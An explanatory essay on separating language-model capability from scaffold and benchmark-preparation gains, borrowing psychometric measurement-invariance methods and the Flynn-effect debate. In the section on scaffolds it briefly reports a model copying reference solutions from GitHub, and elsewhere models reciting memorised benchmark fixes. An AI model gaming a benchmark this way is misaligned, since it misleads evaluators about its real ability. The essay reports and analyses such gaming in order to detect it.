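# Telling model capability from scaffolding gains with tests of measurement invariance

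## What is the difference between a more capable model and a better scaffold?

An AI agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program called the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. The model only turns one piece of text into another, using a large set of numbers, its weights, that developers set by training. The scaffold writes the prompts, runs the commands the model outputs, records the work, controls retries and chooses which answer to submit. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading, and scores have risen fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

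A rise in an agent's benchmark score may come from a better model, a better scaffold or better preparation for the benchmark, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Psychologists faced a similar problem when IQ scores rose from one generation to the next. They used tests of measurement invariance, which check whether people of equal ability get the same scores regardless of group. It helps to know what an agent is made of before considering what these tests could do for AI.

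### One coding task

Django is a Python toolkit for building websites. Its login function used to make a pointless database query when a caller supplied no username. The maintainers fixed this by adding two lines of code that make the function return immediately if the username or password is missing. The fix later became a task, django__django-11451, in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. It passes only if the hidden tests that failed because of the bug now pass and those that passed before still pass.

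A model alone can suggest a fix in words, but it needs a scaffold to open a file or run a test. On its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI describes a simple scaffold that is little more than a loop. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, a list of tools and a budget of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The model replies with some reasoning and one action, such as a search for the login function. The scaffold runs the search, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the log of one such run on a different task, from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model looked over the project, wrote a short script that reproduced the bug, ran it, edited the source code, ran the script again and submitted its fix after 12 steps, though some other tasks took more than 100.

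The scaffold's developer decides much of what happens in such a loop, including what goes into the context, the text that the model reads before each step. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran the same model weights on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified under two configurations. The first showed the model the full history of the run and stopped when the history no longer fit. The second shortened old command outputs as space ran out and added a reminder when the model kept repeating a failing command. With a context window of 20,480 tokens, the first configuration solved 43 tasks and the second solved 72. With 262,144 tokens, they solved similar numbers, so the second configuration helped mostly when the window was small. Lewis tested the changes together, so it is unclear how much each one contributed.

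Tools vary even more. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding scaffolds and counted from 0 tools (in Aider, where the human user picks the files) to 37. Small design details can matter. Anthropic's engineers noticed that models sometimes got file paths wrong after changing directory, so they made the editing tool require full paths. Internet access matters more. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, so network access had raised its score without any gain in programming skill.

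Scaffolds also handle retries. Aider, for instance, checks the code after each edit and sends any errors back to the model, up to a fixed number of rounds. A scaffold may also collect several attempts and choose among them. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce ten candidate edits for every task in SWE-bench Verified. Picking one at random solved 45.8% of the tasks. With the same candidates, the paper's best selection method, which had the model write and run further tests to tell the leading ones apart, solved 57.4%, and a perfect selector would have solved 69.8%.

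Elicitation means trying to get the best performance out of a model through prompting, scaffolding or further training. It can be as simple as adding one line to a prompt. For example, Epoch AI tells the model not to modify the project's tests, since otherwise it might reasonably rename a function and fail because the hidden tests still use the old name.

### Three sources of a higher score

The simplest case is when the model's weights change and the scaffold stays the same. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the SWE-agent scaffold with added tools scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the later Claude Opus 4.

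The scaffold can change while the model's weights stay the same. The same survey lists GPT-4o at 23.2% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless, a fixed sequence of steps that ends in a vote among candidate edits. These figures come from different teams' own reports, so other conditions may have differed too. Epoch AI had more control over its own comparison. It upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, ran key models again and saw their scores improve significantly. But it also raised the token limits and changed the test environments at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

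A model's score can also reflect preparation for the particular test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes giving GPT-5.2 the number of the Django task and a fragment of its description. The model named the right file and function and wrote out the two added lines, though it placed them slightly too early in the function. This is weak evidence on its own, because a good programmer who knows Django could guess that fix from the hint. The result for Gemini 3 Flash is stronger evidence. Given only the number of another Django task, it recited details of the bug report and the repair word for word.

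A model can be prepared for a test without having seen the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchleaking", where the test's own items enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", where a developer trains on similar items or tunes a model to the test's format. The study also reran an experiment on 89 familiar coding tasks with slightly altered requirements or starting code. In the same scaffold, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder, but falls of 13 to 16 points after small changes are about what one would expect if part of the original score came from familiarity.

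These sources overlap. Preparation usually changes the weights, just as a real improvement does, but its gains carry over to fewer new tasks. A model that has become better at debugging will do better on new bugs in unfamiliar code, which it wouldn't do just from memorising two lines of Django. Scaffolds can also be fitted to a test. Lewis chose the settings of the better configuration during earlier development, which included runs on the same families of benchmarks. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) raises the possibility that a developer may train a model on the conventions of one scaffold. The new weights may then give their full benefit only with that scaffold.

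All of this assumes that the test does not change. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, many of which had graded correct solutions as wrong. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired set. The difference between 80.3% and 99.4% does not measure a gain in ability, because some of it comes from better grading.

### Ability of the model, ability of the agent

When a score rises on an unchanged test, two things might have become more capable. One is the agent, meaning this model in this scaffold with these settings. Dan and colleagues report results for a "system" made up of a model, a scaffold and a level of reasoning effort. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly describes testing an agent as "evaluating the harness and the model working together". We can observe an agent's ability fairly directly by running the agent.

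The model's ability is more abstract. It is whatever the weights contribute across scaffolds, and on tasks like the Django one it can only be observed through some scaffold. One approach is to run every model in the same scaffold, which *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) treats as the condition for a valid comparison of models. This rules out different scaffolds as the cause of a gap between models, but the size of the gap can still depend on which scaffold is used. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 beat Inkling by 4.8 percentage points when both models ran in the OpenCode scaffold and by 12.5 points in the Pi scaffold. Another approach is to run each model in the scaffold that suits it best. Ability then means the best performance the model can reach, and the tester can't be sure of having elicited it.

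### Latent ability, difficulty and log-odds

Either kind of ability is latent. Researchers cannot measure it directly, so they infer it from the pattern of successes and failures over many tasks. They use a table with a row for each test taker and a column for each task. One such table for SWE-bench Verified, in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Data*, has 134 rows and 500 columns. Each row is a model in a scaffold, and the chapter warns that an ability estimated from such rows partly reflects the scaffold.

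The simplest model for these tables is the Rasch model, which psychometricians developed for exams. It gives each test taker one number for ability, θ, and each task one number for difficulty, β. Both sit on a scale of log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of that ratio: 0 for a 50% chance, positive above it and negative below. If P is the chance that a given test taker solves a given task, the Rasch formula is

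log-odds of success = ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ − β

Take an agent of ability 1 and a task of difficulty 2. The log-odds are 1 − 2 = −1, the odds are e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and the chance of success is 0.37 / 1.37, about 27%. Now let the agent's ability rise by one logit, to 2. Ability and difficulty are equal, and the chance is 50%. The same improvement looks quite different on easier tasks:

| Difficulty of the task | Chance at ability 1 | Chance at ability 2 | Gain in points |
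|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 0 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| −3 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 |

In each row the odds have grown by the same factor, e, or about 2.7. Researchers prefer logits to percentages when they compare gains because the same gain would barely raise the percentage on a benchmark full of easy tasks. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero of the scale is set by convention.

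Under the Rasch model, two agents that attempt the same tasks and solve the same number of them get the same estimated ability, whichever tasks they solved. An agent that had memorised fifty repairs could therefore tie with one that worked out fifty others. The memorising agent would succeed on particular tasks far more often than θ − β predicts.

A single θ also doesn't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the sum of one number for the model and one for the scaffold. But if a developer changes both at once and the agent gains one logit, a gain of 0.9 from the model and 0.1 from the scaffold predicts exactly the same results as the reverse. Adding more tasks can't show which split is correct. That requires runs in which only the model or only the scaffold changes.

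A more basic worry is what the numbers mean. A task's β is its difficulty for the agents in the table, and *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) treats it as an open question what it would mean for a problem to be intrinsically hard for an AI system.

### How close is the parallel with IQ?

Average scores on intelligence tests rose for decades during the twentieth century, and psychologists disputed whether people had become more intelligent or had become better at the particular tasks on the tests. The same question arises when benchmark scores rise.

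The parallel between human generations and generations of AI is loose in some important ways. Psychologists can test thousands of people from one generation, see how much they differ and which abilities go together, and compare that whole pattern with another generation's. A generation of AI consists of a few systems, often built by the same companies with the same methods. Their developers also choose among designs partly by benchmark score, whereas nobody designed the people born in 1950 to do well on a test. *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020) makes the related point that benchmarks in language research had been used for training as well as testing, whereas an intelligence test examines a learner who already functions without it.

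If an old model's weights survive, researchers can run it in this year's scaffold and see how much of the gain appears. Psychologists can't run a similar test on people, because they would have to give the young adults of 1950 a modern education and test them again.

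## How can one test whether a score means the same thing in two groups?

Psychologists who compare two generations must rely on existing scores, but these contain some evidence about why scores rose. Ability affects many tests at once, some more than others, so a rise in ability should raise scores in a particular pattern. Tests of measurement invariance check for that pattern. They can compare two generations of people or, for instance, the same language models running in two scaffolds.

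The psychometricians Gideon Mellenbergh and William Meredith gave the definition that researchers now use. Write θ for ability, as in the Rasch model, x for a score and v for the group a person belongs to. A test is invariant if

f(x | θ, v) = f(x | θ)

where f is the distribution of scores. In other words, people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores in every group. Once you know someone's ability, learning their group tells you nothing more about the score they are likely to get. Sterner (2025), in *On the Investigation of Measurement Invariance*, gives the example of a depression questionnaire on which younger patients score higher than older patients whose depression is just as severe. A clinic that relied on it would overdiagnose the young and underdiagnose the old.

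Two groups can have very different average scores on an invariant test if they differ in ability. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022) warn in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that without invariance, there may be a real difference between groups even when their scores are equal.

Researchers can't observe ability, θ, so they can't pick out people of equal ability and compare their scores. They need a statistical model that relates the scores to θ.

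### The multigroup factor model

The most popular choice is the multigroup factor model. For each person and each test, it takes the form

score = intercept + loading × ability + residual

The intercept is the score that a person at a fixed reference level of ability can expect, and researchers call that level zero. The loading is the number of points the score rises when ability rises by one point. The residual is everything else, including luck and any skill that only this test requires. It averages out to zero within a group, which leaves

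mean score = intercept + loading × mean ability

Intercepts, loadings and the spread of the residuals can all differ between groups. An invariance test asks whether they do.

Suppose four tests have loadings of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Researchers can estimate these loadings from scores alone, without observing ability, by measuring how the scores vary together within a group. Able people tend to do well on all four tests. Under the model, the covariance of two tests (a measure of how much their scores rise and fall together) equals the product of their loadings times the variance of ability. If ability has a standard deviation of 10, its variance is 100. The covariance of the first and third tests is then 1.0 × 0.6 × 100 = 60, and that of the second and third is 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 = 48. Dividing 48 by 60 gives 0.8, the second test's loading relative to the first's. Estimating loadings this way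 requires many test takers who differ from one another, and AI evaluations often have few.

Researchers estimate each test's loading, which is how steeply its scores rise with ability, from differences between people in the same group. They then use the loadings to predict differences between groups. If the groups differ only in ability, the tests with the highest loadings should show the largest gaps.

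### Four nested models

Researchers fit a series of models, each requiring more parameters to be equal across groups than the one before. With four tests and two groups, they fit each model to 28 observed quantities: four means, four variances and six covariances in each group.

| Model | What it holds equal | Free numbers | What researchers may compare if it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests depend on which abilities | 24 | Nothing yet |
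| Metric | The loadings as well | 21 | How ability relates to other variables, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | 18 | Mean ability |
| Strict | The residual variances as well | 14 | Mean ability, with equal precision |

The configural model assumes only that the same tests depend on the same abilities in both groups. This assumption can fail if, for example, an arithmetic test with long word problems also measures reading in a group that is still learning the language. Scores would then reflect arithmetic in one group but both arithmetic and reading in the other.

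If the configural model fits but the metric model doesn't, the tests depend on the same abilities but to different degrees. A one-point difference in ability then changes the score on at least one test more in one group than in the other. A metric model that fits doesn't by itself show that the loadings are equal, however. Ability has no natural unit, so researchers usually set one test's loading to 1 in both groups. Klößner and Klopp (2017) show in *Metric Measurement Invariance of Latent Variables* that the standard test can then only tell whether the loadings are proportional across groups. If all four loadings were twice as large in the second group and the standard deviation of ability were 5 rather than 10, the covariances would be the same as in a group with equal loadings. Researchers therefore have to assume that at least one loading is equal across groups before they can conclude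 that all of them are.

A comparison of generations depends most on the scalar model. It gives the two groups the same four intercepts but lets the second group have a different mean ability, so that single difference in ability must explain all four differences in mean score. If it can't, people of equal ability but from different groups have different expected scores on at least one test. Some of the gap between the group averages then comes from something other than that ability.

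Strict invariance also requires equal residual variances. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip this step because it makes no difference to comparisons of means. But it can matter for decisions about individuals. Suppose people of the same ability in two groups have an expected score of 50 on a test with a pass mark of 60. If the residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 in one group and 10 in the other, about 2% of these people will pass by luck in the first group and about 16% in the second. Their expected scores are the same but their score distributions differ, so the test doesn't meet the original definition of invariance.

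### How much misfit is too much?

Adding constraints almost always makes a model fit worse, so researchers must decide how much worse is acceptable. The classic method is the chi-square difference test. Each model gets a chi-square statistic, which is larger the further the model's predicted means and covariances are from those in the data. Moving from the metric to the scalar model removes three free parameters. If the intercepts are equal, the statistic will rise by more than 7.8 only about 5% of the time, so researchers treat a larger rise as evidence against equal intercepts.

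This test's result depends heavily on sample size. A small difference between groups that adds 2 to the statistic on average with 500 people will add 20 with 5,000. The test would usually miss the difference in the smaller sample and nearly always detect it in the larger one, even if it was too small to matter.

Many researchers therefore look at other measures of fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) adjusts the misfit for sample size and model complexity, and lower is better. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the misfit with that of a baseline model in which the tests are unrelated, and 1 is the best score. Sterner gives the usual rule of thumb that a rise of at least 0.01 in RMSEA or a fall of at least 0.01 in CFI counts against invariance. A study of a dental questionnaire, *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*,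 instead let RMSEA rise by 0.015 and noted that there was no consensus on the best index or cut-off.

These choices can affect the result. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, found that studies that reported indices like RMSEA and CFI tended to reach higher levels of invariance. These indices may be more lenient than chi-square, or researchers may prefer to report the measure that lets their test pass. Sterner advises against taking fixed cut-offs at face value, because the right cut-off depends on sample size, model complexity and the size of the loadings. It seems more useful to ask how many points the intercepts differ by and whether that difference would change the conclusion.

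Most researchers who compare groups don't seem to test for invariance. *Testing the Tests* (Logvinenko, 2024) describes a review of 96 psychology articles with open data, which contained 929 comparisons. Invariance test results were available for only 4% of the comparisons. When the reviewers tried to run the tests on the published data, even the configural model failed in 58% of cases. *Testing the Tests* also cites a review of research on bias in intelligence test batteries, in which more than half of the publications failed to support invariance across ethnicity, sex, education or age.

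### A ten-point rise on four tests

If mean ability rises by 10 points from one generation to the next and nothing else changes, the four tests with loadings of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 should show gains of 10, 8, 6 and 4 points, or 28 in total. Each gain is the loading times 10, because the intercepts cancel out when we subtract one generation's mean from the other's.

Now suppose the observed gains are 10, 8, 6 and 14. The scalar model attributes all four to a single rise in ability, but no single rise would produce these gains. The closest by least squares, about 11.9 points, predicts gains of 11.9, 9.5, 7.1 and 4.7. These are too high for the first three tests and more than 9 points too low for the fourth. With a reasonably large sample, the scalar model would fit badly.

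Researchers can then let the fourth test have a different intercept in each generation while keeping the other three equal. This is partial invariance. The first three tests now agree on a rise of 10 points in ability, which explains 4 of the 14 points on the fourth test. The other 10 go to the shift in its intercept:

| Test | Loading | Observed gain | Part due to ability | Shift in intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
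| 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | | 38 | 28 | 10 |

So the rise in ability leaves 10 of the 38 points unexplained. Those points can still reflect a real difference. If the fourth test measures vocabulary and the younger generation reads more, its members know more words than their gain in general ability would predict. Whether to call the extra points "bias" depends on what one wants the test to measure.

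A shift in intercept adds the same number of points at every level of ability, which psychometricians call uniform bias. A change in loading causes non-uniform bias, where the size of the gap depends on a person's ability. A changed loading could also have produced the 14-point gain. If the ability scale has its zero at the older generation's mean, and the fourth test's loading rose from 0.4 to 1.4 while its intercept stayed the same, the younger generation, with a mean ability of 10, would gain 1.4 × 10 = 14 points. But the fourth test would also covary much more strongly with the others. If ability still has a variance of 100, the fourth test's covariance with the first would be 140 in the younger generation, compared with 40 in the older one. The metric model would therefore fail before the intercepts were tested, which is one reason to test loadings first.

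There is also a method that puts both groups into one equation:

score = intercept + loading × ability + b × group + residual

Here "group" is 0 for the older generation and 1 for the younger, and b is the effect of belonging to the younger generation at equal ability. b is 10 for the fourth test and 0 for the others. Psychometricians call this a MIMIC model ("multiple indicators, multiple causes"), and Leitgöb and colleagues point out that it needs fewer people than the multigroup model. The standard form assumes equal loadings, so it can't detect non-uniform bias unless researchers add a term that lets the effect of ability differ by group.

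Full invariance is rare in survey research. The psychologist Louis Thurstone wrote in 1935 that a test should draw on the same abilities in one population as in another, and the statistician Harold Hotelling wrote in the margin, "Is this possible?" (reproduced in Sterner). Partial invariance is a common compromise, and Putnick and Bornstein found that researchers reported it for about a third of invariance tests. Some methodologists suggest that two tests with equal loadings and intercepts are enough to compare means. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a few studies found this insufficient, but that detailed simulations in 2019 found partial invariance sufficient under various conditions.

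Researchers can check the whole procedure by giving one group an advantage on purpose. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) reports five experiments, two of which randomly assigned people to watch either a video explaining the rules behind figural matrices (puzzles in which one works out the missing figure in a grid) or an irrelevant video. Everyone then took intelligence tests and matrices tests. People who had learned the rules did better on the matrices than their intelligence would predict, and invariance failed severely. This resembles the case of the fourth test above, except that the researchers knew what had caused the extra points.

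Two further experiments taught people that ability can grow. A twin study indicated that these lessons affected the questionnaire about that belief but not other variables. Invariance between the treated and untreated groups held before the lessons but not afterwards. The untreated group's scores stayed invariant over time, so taking the questionnaire twice doesn't explain the loss of invariance. This is good evidence that invariance tests can detect an influence on only one measure. An influence on all the measures would be much harder to detect.

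### Differential item functioning

The same reasoning works for single tasks, where the outcome is success or failure. Psychometricians call a single task an item. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people of equal ability have different chances of solving it depending on their group. *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing* treats DIF as the absence of invariance.

The Rasch model describes each task only by its difficulty, β. To describe both types of bias, one also needs a slope, α:

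log-odds of success = α(θ − β)

The slope α is how much the log-odds rise when ability rises by one unit. It corresponds to a loading, and difficulty corresponds to an intercept. If α is 1 for every task, the model reduces to the Rasch model.

Consider a task with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1 in the first group. In the second group it might be easier, with a difficulty of 0, or it might have the same difficulty but only half the slope. The chances of success are then:

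| Ability | First group | Second group, if difficulty is 0 | Second group, if slope is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 73.1% |

When only the difficulty changes, members of the second group have an advantage of exactly one logit at every level of ability, although in percentage points it is bigger in the middle than at the ends. When the slope changes, the weaker members of the second group do better than their counterparts in the first group and the stronger members do worse. Averaging over all members could easily hide this, since the two effects may cancel out.

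A lower slope means that success on the task depends less on ability. This could happen if some members of a group had memorised the answer, as some language models appear to have done with the Django tasks. Strong members would probably have solved the task anyway, so memorising helps weak members most. It would also make the task easier on average, so difficulty and slope would change together.

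### Anchor tasks

To test for DIF, researchers need an estimate of each person's ability that doesn't depend on the task under study. They get it from anchor tasks, which they assume work alike in both groups. With 20 anchors, for example, they might take everyone who solved 12 and compare how often each group solved the task under study. If 50% solved it in the first group and 73% in the second, the difference is about one logit. They then repeat the comparison for people who solved 8 anchors, or 16. If the difference stays near one logit at each anchor score, this suggests that the task's difficulty differs between the groups, while a difference that shrinks or changes sign suggests that its slope does.

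It is hard to know whether the anchors themselves work alike in both groups. Suppose members of the second group had memorised the answers to several of them. Someone in that group who solved 12 anchors would tend to be less able than someone in the first group who solved 12. On a new task that nobody had seen, the second group would tend to do worse than people in the first group with the same anchor score, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the task was biased against the second group. To discover the mistake, the researcher would have to test the anchors for DIF, which requires other anchors.

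The example with four tests has the same problem. Dividing a test's gain by its loading gives the implied rise in ability. For the first three tests, this is 10/1.0, 8/0.8 and 6/0.6, which all equal 10 points, while for the fourth it is 14/0.4 = 35. The calculation above used the first three tests as anchors. If we use the fourth instead, ability rose by 35 points, so the first three tests should have gained 35, 28 and 21 points, and their intercepts must have fallen by 25, 20 and 15. This account fits the observed gains just as exactly.

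Most people would still prefer the first account because it needs one shift rather than three. A common procedure relies on the same preference. Researchers start by using every task as an anchor, drop the ones that show DIF, and repeat until the set stops changing. This works well if only a few tasks are biased. If most of the tasks have become easier for the second group, the procedure may keep those and drop the unbiased ones.

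Newer methods avoid picking anchors by hand, but they also need an assumption about how common bias is. The alignment method chooses group means that minimise non-invariance, assuming that most loadings and intercepts are equal across groups and a few differ. Another approach lets every loading and intercept differ slightly between groups. If the differences have a variance of 0.01, for example, about 95% of them will be between -0.2 and 0.2. Leitgöb and colleagues advise caution with this approach when the differences are large or systematic, because it pulls the estimates for a biased test towards the rest and distorts those for the unbiased tests. A 10-point shift on one test out of four could cause this problem.

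It's better to have a reason from outside the data to trust the anchors. For instance, if the second group could not have seen certain tasks beforehand, at least memorised answers can't explain its success on them.

### Causes that look like ability

Suppose that ability rose by only 5 points, which raised scores on the four tests by 5, 4, 3 and 2 points, and that something else raised them by the same amounts again. The total gains would be 10, 8, 6 and 4, exactly what a 10-point rise in ability would give. The scalar model would therefore fit perfectly, and its estimate of the rise in ability would be 10 points instead of 5.

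For this to happen, the other cause has to raise every score in proportion to its loading. It could do so if, for example, the older generation took the tests in a second language and the younger one in its first, and the tests with the highest loadings also had the most text. Testing more people wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because they predict the same means. A new test with a high loading and very little text might, since the language explanation predicts a smaller gain on it.

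Similar loadings make it even easier to be misled. If all four tests had a loading of 0.7, any change that added 7 points to every test, such as more generous marking, would look like a 10-point rise in ability. A battery whose loadings range from 0.4 to 1.0 is less likely to pass the invariance test by accident. A pass also means more in a large sample than in a small one, where the researchers may have had too little data to detect a difference.

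A failed invariance test is more informative, provided that the factor model describes the scores reasonably well. The model can go wrong if, for example, many people get close to full marks on one of the tests. Their scores can't rise much further, so the gain on that test will be too small for its loading even if only ability changed. If the model has no such problem, failure shows that a rise in ability can't be the whole cause of the gains, though ability may still have risen. In the example with gains of 10, 8, 6 and 14, ability still accounts for 28 of the 38 points if the first three tests are sound.

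Some methodologists think psychologists make too much of failed invariance tests. Logvinenko reports that Robitzsch and Lüdtke, for instance, argue that a lack of statistical invariance doesn't usually threaten the validity of conclusions about group differences, and that they would use the tests only to explore data. Logvinenko thinks a failed test doesn't necessarily rule out comparing the groups, but provides information that researchers shouldn't ignore. This seems right to me when the question is why scores rose.

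In the matrices experiments, the researchers could identify the video as the cause of the extra points because they had randomly assigned who watched which video. From the scores alone, they could have concluded that something besides intelligence had raised performance on the matrices, but not that it was a video.

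## Were the generational gains in IQ scores gains in general intelligence?

Psychologists call the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries in the 1980s. Invariance tests show that a rise in general intelligence can't fully explain the gains, but they don't show that general intelligence stayed the same. In most of the data sets where researchers could separate broad abilities from more particular skills, both seem to have risen.

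Researchers observe the effect in two ways. The first is to give the same group the old and new versions of an IQ test. Publishers revise a test every decade or two and set the average score on the new version to 100. If a group averages 100 on the new version and 106 on the old one, the average person now does about 6 points better than the average person did when the old version came out. The second way is to give the same test to successive generations. Both methods have problems. The new version may contain easier or harder questions than the old one, and samples collected decades apart may differ in ways that have nothing to do with when people were born.

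The gains are large on either method. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. They found that the gains depended on the kind of test:

| Kind of test | Example of a task | Gain in IQ points per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid (reasoning with little prior knowledge) | Give the next number in a series | 4.1 |
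| Spatial | Recognise a cube after rotating it | 3.0 |
| Full-scale (an average over a battery) | A mixture | 2.8 |
| Crystallised (acquired knowledge) | Name the capital of a country | 2.1 |

The gains were also uneven over time. IQ scores rose by about 0.72 points a year between the world wars but only 0.21 points a year during the Second World War, and scores on tests of crystallised intelligence hardly rose after 1987.

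The full-scale gains add up to nearly 30 points, or about two standard deviations. By the norms of 2013, the average person of 1909 would score about 70, the usual threshold for intellectual disability. It is hard to believe that half the population of 1909 was intellectually disabled, so either the tests don't measure quite the same thing in both periods, or they measure something narrower than intelligence.

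### Correlating the gains with g

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The general factor, or g, is the single latent variable that accounts for much of this correlation, and many psychologists use it as their working definition of general intelligence. A test's g loading is how strongly its scores are related to g.

The psychologist Arthur Jensen had a method for testing whether a difference in scores was a difference in g. For gains between generations, a researcher correlates the g loadings of the subtests in an IQ battery with their gains in standard deviations. If g rose, the subtests with the highest loadings should have gained the most, so the correlation should be positive. Psychologists call this the method of correlated vectors, and a positive correlation a "Jensen effect".

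The method gave contradictory answers. *The Differentiation Hypothesis and the Flynn Effect* (Juan-Espinosa, Cuevas and colleagues, 2006) reviews the early dispute. In 1999, J. Philippe Rushton argued that gains on the Wechsler tests, a widely used family of IQ batteries, were not gains in g. Flynn reanalysed Rushton's data, but ranked the subtests by their correlation with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of figural reasoning, and found a positive correlation between loadings and gains. Olev Must and colleagues found a negative correlation in Estonia, while Roberto Colom and colleagues found a correlation of +0.707 in Spain.

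Later studies mostly found negative correlations between subtests' g loadings and their score gains. *The secular rise in IQs in the Netherlands*, by te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, found small to modest ones in two Dutch batteries with large samples. Their meta-analysis, *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013), combined 11 results from five papers, covering 16,663 people, and estimated a correlation of −0.38 after correcting for statistical artefacts. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) take this as evidence that the gains are largely environmental, because subtests with higher g loadings also tend to be more heritable.

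Flynn and Rushton could reach opposite conclusions from the same data because a test's g loading depends on what one takes g to be. A factor extracted from a battery reflects the tests in it, and the Wechsler batteries contain a lot of vocabulary and general knowledge. Pietschnig and Voracek likewise classed crystallised tests as the most closely related to g and fluid tests as the least, so the large gains on fluid tests counted as gains on tests with low g loadings. A psychologist who thinks figural reasoning is the best measure of g would reach the opposite conclusion from the same gains.

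The correlations are also imprecise. A typical Wechsler battery has about 11 subtests, so each correlation is based on about 11 pairs of numbers. Even if loadings and gains were unrelated, the correlation would be above 0.6 or below −0.6 about one time in twenty. Testing more people makes each loading and gain more accurate but doesn't add more pairs.

### What the correlation misses

Even with hundreds of subtests, the correlation could lead to the wrong conclusion. It measures how closely the gains and loadings fit a straight line, but the gains are proportional to the loadings only if that line passes through zero.

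The four tests from the earlier example, which have loadings of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and equal standard deviations, show how badly this can go wrong. In the first case below, ability rises by 10 points and something else adds 10 points to the fourth test. In the second, ability rises by 1 point and more generous marking adds 9 points to every test.

| | Ability +10, fourth test +10 | Ability +1, every test +9 |
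|---|---|---|
| Gain on test 1 (loading 1.0) | 10 | 10.0 |
| Gain on test 2 (loading 0.8) | 8 | 9.8 |
| Gain on test 3 (loading 0.6) | 6 | 9.6 |
| Gain on test 4 (loading 0.4) | 14 | 9.4 |
| Share of the total gain due to ability | 74% | 7% |
| Correlation of gains with loadings | −0.38 | +1.00 |

In the first case, ability accounts for most of the gain, yet the correlation is −0.38, the same as in the meta-analysis. In the second, ability accounts for almost none of the gain, yet the correlation is perfect. So a correlation of −0.38 is compatible with a large rise in g. It suggests that something other than g also raised the scores, but doesn't show by how much.

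Testing the scalar model would reveal both problems in a large enough sample, because the model requires a single rise in ability to reproduce the actual gains, not just their order. Researchers also check first that the loadings are the same in both generations, which the method of correlated vectors assumes.

### Five data sets

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) applied the multigroup factor model to five comparisons of generations. Three used Dutch data: adults' scores on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) from 1967 and 1999, Differential Aptitude Test scores from 1984 and 1995, and children's scores on a test called the RAKIT from 1982 and 1993. The other two were reanalyses of Must's Estonian data and of scores from Danish men called up for military service.

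Total IQ on the Dutch WAIS rose by 19.8 points between 1967 and 1999, or about 6 points a decade. Wicherts and colleagues modelled the 11 subtests with three latent abilities, or common factors, instead of a single g. They first required the loadings to be equal in both generations. This raised the chi-square statistic by 4.8 with 9 degrees of freedom, well below the 16.9 that would have counted against equal loadings. The subtests seem to have depended on the three abilities in much the same way in both generations.

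They then required equal intercepts, so rises in three abilities had to account for the gains on all 11 subtests. The chi-square statistic rose by 88.4. With 8 degrees of freedom (11 minus 3), any rise above 15.5 counts against equal intercepts.

Scores on two subtests, Similarities and Comprehension, had risen more than the factor model predicted. In Similarities, people say what two things have in common, and in Comprehension they answer questions about practical situations and social rules. Flynn gave the example of asking what dogs and rabbits have in common. The expected answer is that both are mammals, but Flynn thought an American in 1900 would more likely have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. People who had spent longer at school would find it more natural to classify the animals, even if they were no better at reasoning in general. This is one possible explanation of the extra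 gain on Similarities, but we can't use the factor model to distinguish it from others, such as a change in how examiners marked the answers.

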